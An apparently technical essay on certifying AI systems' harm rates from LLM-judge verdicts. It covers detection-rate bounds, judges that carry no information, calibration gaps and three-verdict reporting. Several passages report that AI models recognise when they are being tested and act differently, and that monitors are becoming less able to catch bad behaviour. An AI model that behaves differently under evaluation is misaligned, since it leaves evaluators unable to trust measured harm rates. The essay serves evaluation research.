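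Like the two-part bound, this divides a measured rate by a detection rate, but it uses the detector's lowest detection rate on any kind of harmful post instead of its average. An average is safe only if the system can't shift towards the harms that the detector detects least reliably. The same applies to human labels, so Burnat and Davidson add a term for labelling errors and warn that average agreement between annotators is not a valid value for it, because the platform can concentrate on the few versions that annotators dispute.

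Their proof covers only a fixed, published list of versions, so it does not extend to a platform that creates new ones. They tested the method only on synthetic data. A language model can always produce new wording, so an evaluator can't list every version in advance. Developers may also create the same problem unintentionally. If they train a model to reduce its flags, or release whichever version has the fewest, the flag rate may fall because the model does less harm or because its harms have become harder for the judge to detect. Error rates measured before that training do not apply after it.

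Newer AI agents may also be harder to judge even if nobody trained them against the judge. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concerns monitors that read an agent's actions and written reasoning. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, draws on AISI's tests of models before release. It concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than expected. An s measured on last year's agents may therefore be too high for this year's.

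A model that suspects it is being tested can behave differently, which changes the harm rate itself. OpenAI says its models recognise tests more easily with each generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the test runs with similar situations in real use of its coding tool, Codex. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 24% of real ones.

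The six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although the test and real situations matched only approximately. This is the opposite of the usual concern that models behave better when they think they are being tested. The models may have done worse because they misread the test's purpose. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. An evaluator who knows that a model suspects a test therefore still can't tell whether the measured harm rate is too high or too low.

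Suppose the system treats each request the same in testing and in use, and only the mix of requests differs. If no kind of request is more than c times as common in use as in the test, the harm rate in use is at most c times the rate in the test. To claim a rate below 1% in use with c = 2, the evaluator would certify that the test rate is below 0.5%. No such bound holds for a model that treats the same request differently when it detects signs of a test. Human audits help in that case only if they sample outputs from real use, because auditing test outputs measures the model's behaviour in the test.

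## When the judge cannot support any claim

If a judge flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, neither a better formula nor a larger evaluation set can make certification possible. In that case s = f and J = 0, so the flag rate, f + Jθ, equals f for every true harm rate θ and gives no information about it.

### A judge that carries no information

Suppose J = 0, so the judge flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate. Suppose also that the evaluator has only the judge's verdicts on n outputs and on a calibration set with fixed numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. Then any procedure with a Type-I error of at most α will certify that the harm rate is below the threshold with probability at most α, however safe the system is.

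1. The number of flags in the evaluation set is binomial with rate f, and the two calibration counts are binomial with rates s and f. None of these distributions depends on θ.
2. A very safe system and a system exactly at the threshold therefore produce any given data set with the same probability, so the procedure certifies them equally often.
3. Certifying the system at the threshold is a Type-I error, which happens with probability at most α. The same limit therefore applies to the safe system.

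The proof holds for any n, even if the evaluator knows s and f exactly. At α = 5%, the evaluator would do as well by ignoring the data and certifying one system in 20 at random. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (Bertanha and Moreira, 2016) traces results of this kind back to the 1950s and describes such tests as having "power limited by size".

Human labels can still identify the true rate. As before, if people label a random sample of 299 of the system's own outputs and find none harmful, the audit certifies a rate below 1%. The judge adds no information to this audit.

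Without any human labels, even a perfect judge can't support a certificate. A perfect judge that flags 0.1% of outputs because 0.1% are harmful produces the same data as a useless judge that flags 0.1% of outputs regardless of harm. With the useless judge, the true harm rate could be above the threshold, so a valid procedure can certify at most 5% of the time in either case. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove the matching result for intervals, that a valid 95% confidence interval for θ computed from language models' verdicts alone must cover the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time. Assuming that the judge flags harmful outputs at least as often as harmless ones doesn't help, because the two rates could still be equal.

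Feng and colleagues exclude s = f from the start, but certification is almost as difficult when J is just above zero. Suppose f is 50%, s is 51% and τ is 1%. The flag rate is then 50% for a harmless system and 50.01% for a system at the threshold. Even with s and f known exactly, telling the two apart with 80% power takes about 155 million judged outputs, and an error of 0.01 percentage points in f would erase the difference.

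No sample size n is large enough for every J above zero. *Some Properties of Tests for Possibly Unidentified Parameters* shows more generally that no test of a possibly unidentified parameter is uniformly consistent, and that a test whose Type-I error is exactly α throughout the null hypothesis can have a Type-II error as high as 1 − α.

### A judge with the sign reversed

If J is negative, the judge flags harmful outputs less often than harmless ones, and the corrected test certifies the wrong systems. Suppose the judge flags 20% of harmful outputs and 30% of harmless ones, the evaluator knows both rates, and τ is 10%. The corrected threshold τ′ is then 29%, and with 10,000 judged outputs the critical flag rate is about 28.3%. A system whose outputs are half harmful passes because its flag rate is 25%, while a system with no harmful outputs has a flag rate of 30% and fails.

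Feng and colleagues' method still works if the evaluator reverses the inequality, but their algorithm does not check the sign of J. Obradović mentions an equivalent fix, swapping the test's verdicts. If a "harmless" verdict counts as a flag, this judge has s = 80% and f = 70%.

Both repairs require the evaluator to know the sign of J. With 20 harmful and 20 harmless calibration outputs, this judge would appear to have a positive J about 18% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured a negative J, about −0.10, for one judge on one model's difficult responses. The two-part bound is safe here because it assumes nothing about the sign of J.

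### A judge with J close to zero

The Rogan–Gladen estimate divides by the judge's measured J. One judge that Fiedler tested had a measured J of 0.094, with an interval from −0.056 to 0.247, so the data could not show whether it was useful, useless or reversed.

Statisticians have known since the 1980s that ordinary confidence intervals fail in problems like this. Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1-α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, showed that for most regressions with measurement error in the explanatory variables, no interval for the key parameters has both positive confidence and finite expected length. Hwang and Liu (1992), in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*, point out that an approximate interval of finite length can consequently have a minimum coverage of zero at every fixed sample size, even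 if it has the promised coverage as the sample grows.

*Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models* (Dufour, 1997) covers ratios and parameters with a limited range, so its results apply to a harm rate, which must lie between 0 and 1. At J = 0, a valid 95% interval for θ must span the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time. For J close to zero, it must span nearly all of that range about as often. Intervals made by adding and subtracting standard errors generally don't do this, and Dufour warns that corrected standard errors and bootstrap methods don't solve the problem.

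For example, a judge might flag 10% of all outputs, whether or not they are harmful. The evaluator has 20 harmful calibration outputs, and so many harmless and judged outputs that p̂ and f̂ are both almost exactly 10%. The numerator of the Rogan–Gladen estimate, p̂ − f̂, is then essentially zero, and so are the estimate and its standard error. There is a 32% chance that the judge flags three or more of the 20 harmful outputs, which makes the estimated J positive. The evaluator then reports an upper bound of zero on the harm rate, even if 90% of the system's outputs are harmful. In a less extreme case, with 10,000 harmless labels and a million judged outputs, the ordinary upper bound still falls below 25% about 29% of the time.

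Feng and colleagues' test does much better in the extreme case, certifying only 1.1% of the time. It computes the safety margin for a system at the threshold, so the margin includes the uncertainty in ŝ even when the estimated harm rate is zero.

A bound that is valid for every s and f widens without any special rule when the judge cannot support a claim. If the judge flags two of the 20 harmful outputs, the expected number, s_L is 1.2%. Dividing a flag rate of 10% by 1.2% gives about 8, so the two-part bound is capped at 100%. It falls below 100% only if the judge flags at least six of the 20, which also happens 1.1% of the time.

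### Why checking J first does not help

Reporting the ordinary interval for θ only when an interval for J excludes zero does not restore the guarantee.

Suppose s is 20% and f is 10%, so the judge is weak but not useless. The system is exactly at the threshold, and the evaluator again has 20 harmful calibration outputs and knows p and f almost exactly. The 95% interval for J excludes zero only if the judge flags at least six of the 20, which happens 20% of the time. The estimate of J is then at least 20%, while the true value is 10%. With six flags, the ordinary 95% upper bound is 92% of the true rate, and more flags make it lower. Every upper bound reported after passing the check is therefore below the true rate, so the system gets a false certificate 20% of the time.

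The check prevents none of these errors, because the samples that pass it are the ones in which ŝ happens to be much too high. Dufour's results explain why the check can't work in general. They hold even if the analyst rules out the unidentified case, because the same problem occurs at every value of J near zero.

Checking J before using a valid bound cannot raise the Type-I error, because the check can only withhold certificates. In the same example, the exact 95% lower bound on s exceeds the true 20% only if the judge flags at least eight of the 20, which happens 3.2% of the time. Using that bound in the correction therefore keeps the Type-I error at 3.2%.

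The two-part bound doesn't need the check. If both of its confidence bounds hold and their ratio is at most τ, then f is at most τ times s. A correct certificate at 1% therefore implies that the judge flags harmful outputs at least 100 times as often as harmless ones. Fiedler recommends reporting J as a warning about unreliable estimates, which is good advice for readers, but a reassuring J can't replace a valid bound.

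### Kinds of output missing from the calibration set

A judge can be accurate overall while the evaluator knows nothing about its errors on some kinds of output. Ameur and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that identifying the true rate requires calibration data with both classes for every kind of output the system produces, and a nonzero J for each kind. The evaluator can then correct each kind's flag rate separately and average the results. As before, they assume that the judge treats a given kind of output the same way whichever system produced it.

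Suppose these conditions fail for a share ρ of the outputs. Let w_x be the share of outputs of kind x, and let p_x, s_x and f_x be its flag rate and error rates. The covered kinds contribute

ν = Σ w_x (p_x − f_x) / (s_x − f_x)

to the true rate. The uncovered ones can contribute anything from 0 to ρ, so θ lies in the set [ν, ν + ρ]. This is Ameur and colleagues' Proposition 1. If the calibration set contains neither class for the uncovered kinds, no method can narrow the set without further assumptions. The judge might have s = f on those outputs, with both equal to the observed flag rate, and then any harm rate fits the data.

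In Ameur and colleagues' example, θ is an agent's success rate, ν is 0.445 and ρ is 0.20, so the set is [0.445, 0.645]. The true rate is 0.525. Extrapolating from short runs to long ones gives 0.431, which is below every value consistent with the data.

To certify a harm rate below 1%, the evaluator needs ν + ρ to be below 1%, so uncovered outputs must make up less than 1% of the total. This is hard to achieve by collecting more calibration labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 kinds of agent run, defined by length, task family and use of tools, and counted a kind as covered if it had at least five labels of each class. With 600 labels, the covered kinds made up 20.9% of the target system's runs. With 4,800 labels, they made up 80.5%, so the upper end of the set would still be at least 19.5%.

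For an upper bound, only missing harmful examples leave such a gap, because the two-part bound needs no harmless ones.

Reviewing a small random sample can greatly reduce the uncertainty from a small gap in the calibration set. Suppose 3% of the outputs are in a language that the calibration set doesn't include. If reviewers read 150 random outputs in that language and find no harm, the 97.5% upper bound on that language's harm rate is 2.4%. Those outputs then add 0.07 percentage points to the overall bound instead of 3.

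### Several judges and no human labels

We would not need human labels if we could find the judges' errors by comparing their verdicts with one another. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a statistical solution to the same problem for doctors rating patients whose true diagnosis was unknown.

One judge's answers alone are not enough to bound the harm rate. In *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) considers a classifier that has labelled 1,000 items. Before anyone sees its answers, there are 167,668,501 possible combinations of how many items truly have each label and how many of each it labelled correctly. Seeing the answers reduces these to about 250,000, but they still include every number of harmful items from 0 to 1,000.

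With three judges, the true rate is identified if their errors are independent, meaning that among harmful outputs, and separately among harmless ones, one judge's verdict tells nothing about another's. Each judge must also have a positive J. Let c_jk be the covariance between the verdicts of judges j and k, and let T be the average product of all three judges' deviations from their own flag rates. Ameur and colleagues' Theorem 3 starts from

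c_jk = θ(1 − θ) J_j J_k and T = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) J₁ J₂ J₃.

Squaring T and dividing by the three covariances cancels every J:

T² / (c₁₂ c₁₃ c₂₃) = (1 − 2θ)² / [θ(1 − θ)].

The evaluator can compute the left side from the verdicts alone and then solve for θ. There are two possible solutions, one above one half and one below, and the sign of T determines which is correct. Two judges are not enough because they provide only three equations for five unknowns.

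This result does not hold when the judges share errors. In the extreme case, the three judges are copies of one model and always agree. The formula then takes their flag rate as the true harm rate and gives each judge an s of 100% and an f of zero. With three copies of the lenient judge, which flags 60 of 10,000 outputs when 125 are harmful, the formula would give a harm rate of 0.6% instead of the true 1.25%.

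Real judges fall in between. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer expect language models' errors to be dependent because the models share training text, benchmarks, synthetic data and alignment methods. Ameur and colleagues quote an analysis of three judges in which the dependence was between 0.41 and 0.70 after accounting for the true label and the length of the run. Two of those judges were built on the same model.

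Ameur and colleagues also simulated judges with a shared source of error. Assuming independence gave an estimated rate of 0.502 when the true rate was 0.525. Allowing for a limited amount of dependence gives a range of possible rates instead. When the limit matched the dependence in the simulation, the range was 0.413 to 0.597. The three judges' verdicts can't establish this limit, so the evaluator needs human labels or other outside evidence to justify it. As the simulated dependence grew, the average error of the label-free method rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points, while a random human audit of 10% of the outputs kept it below 1 point.

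A panel is more useful when the evaluator does have human labels. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that the division used in the two-part bound also works for scores. If harmful outputs have an average score of at least a, the true rate is at most the overall average score divided by a. For a single judge's yes-or-no flags, this bound is the best possible without more information about the judge, but the spread of a panel's scores can tighten it.

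Suppose two judges both flag 1% of outputs and exactly one of them flags another 4%. An output scores 1 if both judges flag it, ½ if one does and 0 if neither does, so the average score is 3%. If harmful outputs average at least 0.8, at most 1.67% of outputs can be harmful, because only 1% of outputs score 1 and the rest score ½ or less. Dividing 3% by 0.8 gives a looser bound of 3.75%, because it ignores how few outputs score 1. The 1.67% bound holds however the two judges' errors are related.

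### A rule with more than one reading

Human labels can also fail to identify the rate if the definition of harm is ambiguous. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to label comments as toxic or safe. The comment "That was a brilliant move, genius" is toxic if "toxic" includes sarcastic personal attacks, but safe if it includes only literal insults.

Suppose the two readings disagree on a share D of the inputs, and the labels come from a model or person who applies the instruction without indicating which reading the instruction's author intended. Anahtarci's Theorem 3.2 shows that any method of learning the rule from these labels has an expected error of at least D/2 under one of the readings. Any answer to a disputed input is wrong under one reading, so the two error rates add up to at least D. The labels look the same whichever reading the author intended, so collecting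 more of them can't reduce the larger error below D/2.

The difference between the harm rates under the two readings is what matters for a certificate, and it can be anything from 0 to D. If 0.4% of outputs contain literal insults and another 2% contain only sarcastic attacks, the harm rate is 0.4% under the narrow reading and 2.4% under the broad one. Certifying that the rate is below 1% based on the narrow reading would mislead anyone who assumed the broad one. The evaluator has to specify in the written rule which reading applies, or certify the rate under the broader reading.

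Anahtarci also audited a small open model, Qwen 2.5-3B, to measure how ambiguous an instruction was to the model. Given a moderation prompt, the model assigned a probability of at least 20% to both labels on 29 of 100 inputs. After allowing for sampling error, this gave a lower bound of 8.4% on the worst-case error. Two control tasks with exact rules gave a lower bound of zero, as expected.

However, a paraphrase of the moderation prompt also gave a bound of zero, because the model put nearly all its probability on one label. A bound of zero is therefore not evidence that a rule is clear or that a system is safe. The 8.4% describes this model and prompt, not how people understand the instruction. When Anahtarci wrote out two possible readings as explicit clauses, the test that would have linked the bound to those readings failed.

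### Three verdicts

Dufour (2003) observes that researchers commonly propose tests for many hypotheses that are not testable at all. An evaluation report therefore needs a third verdict, besides "certified" and "not certified", for cases where the judge cannot support any claim. Ameur and colleagues' algorithm for ranking agents similarly gives a single estimate only where the data identify one, and otherwise reports a set.

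1. Before collecting data, fix the population, the written rule, τ, α and the method for computing the bound.
2. If the plan includes a random human audit of this system's outputs, compute the bound from the audit. Certify if it is at or below τ, and otherwise report "not certified". The judge's faults can't invalidate either verdict.
3. Without an audit, look for gaps that more judging can't close. These are a lack of labelled harmful examples for kinds of output that make up a share τ or more, no good reason to think that s carries over to this system, or readings of the rule that could put its harm rate on both sides of τ. If there is such a gap, report "no claim possible".
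4. Compute the judge-based bound, adding the share of any smaller uncovered group. Certify if the total is at or below τ.
5. If it is above τ, compare the lower bound on s with an upper bound on f. If s_L is no higher, the calibration data do not show that the judge is informative, so report "no claim possible". Otherwise report "not certified".

The evaluator looks at J only in the last step, after the bound has failed, so a lucky estimate of J can't produce a certificate.

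| Verdict | What it means | What it does not mean |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | The bound is at or below τ, and the procedure certifies a system at or above τ at most 5% of the time | That the probability of this system being below τ is 95%, or that the system is safe in other uses |
| Not certified | The data are informative but don't rule out a rate of τ or more | That the true rate is above τ |
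| No claim possible | The data fit rates on both sides of τ, and judging more outputs would not change this | That the system is dangerous, or that a low flag count is reassuring |

Showing that a system is above τ is a separate claim, which needs a lower bound and its own limit on error.

The wording should let a reader see which assumptions the verdict depends on. For a threshold of 1%, an evaluator could write:

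- "We certify at the 5% level that fewer than 1% of this system's replies to requests of this kind are harmful under the attached rule. This assumes that the judge catches this system's harms as often as it caught the harms in our calibration set."
- "Our data do not show that fewer than 1% of replies are harmful. The 95% upper bound is 1.5%. We have not shown that the rate is above 1%."
- "We make no claim about this system's harm rate. The judge labelled 5,000 replies, but we could not show that it flags harmful replies more often than harmless ones. Its flag count is not evidence in either direction."

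### Three small data sets

Suppose an evaluator sets τ = 1% and α = 5%, chooses the two-part bound in advance, finds no gaps at step 3 and has no random audit. The table shows three possible results, each with 5,000 judged outputs.

| | First system | Second system | Third system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags in 5,000 outputs | 12 | 45 | 950 |
| Known harms caught | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 9 of 30 |
| False alarms on harmless outputs | 4 of 500 | 4 of 500 | 60 of 300 |
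| Upper bound on the flag rate | 0.42% | 1.20% | 20.1% |
| Lower bound on s | 79.6% | 79.6% | 14.7% |
| Two-part bound on the harm rate | 0.53% | 1.51% | 100% |
| Verdict | certified | not certified | no claim possible |

The second system may well be very safe. A judge that flags 0.8% of harmless outputs would raise about 40 flags on a system that did no harm, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate of this system's harm rate is only 0.11%. The two-part bound does not correct for false alarms, so judging more outputs at the same flag rate would never bring it below 1.13%. Human labels could bring the bound below that, either by adding harmless calibration outputs and using a three-part bound, or by auditing flagged and unflagged outputs. The evaluator would need fresh data and would have to count both the first attempt and the new one towards α.

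For the third system, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is −10% and the ordinary upper bound is 35%. Someone using that bound with a threshold of 40% would have certified the system, even though the data can't exclude any harm rate. The upper bound on f is 25%, above the lower bound of 14.7% on s, so step 5 gives "no claim possible".

A random audit could still certify this third system without using the judge. If the evaluator had planned for both attempts and given each an error probability of 2.5%, the audit would need 368 clean outputs instead of 299.

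### Declining to label single outputs

Refusing to make a claim about a rate is different from letting a judge decline to label an output. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) developed a judge that checks factual answers and can decline to label them. If the judge is too uncertain about an answer, it searches the web and tries again. If it is still too uncertain, it gives no verdict. They use Clopper–Pearson bounds on labelled examples to choose how much uncertainty to allow, so that the error rate among the judge's verdicts stays below a chosen limit.

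A low error rate among the judge's verdicts isn't enough to certify a harm rate. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a judge that calls everything harmless is wrong only 1% of the time, but s, the share of harmful outputs it flags, is zero. The evaluator needs to measure s on harmful outputs.

Outputs without a verdict also leave a gap, as missing calibration data does. If the judge gives no verdict on 5% of outputs and is always right about the rest, the true rate can be as much as 5 percentage points above the rate it reports. The gap can be far larger in practice. Badshah and colleagues tested a judge, Qwen3-14B, that with an error limit of 20% was confident enough to give a verdict on only about 45% of the answers to one set of trivia questions before it searched the web. To certify a harm rate with such a judge, reviewers would have to label a random sample of the outputs it left undecided.
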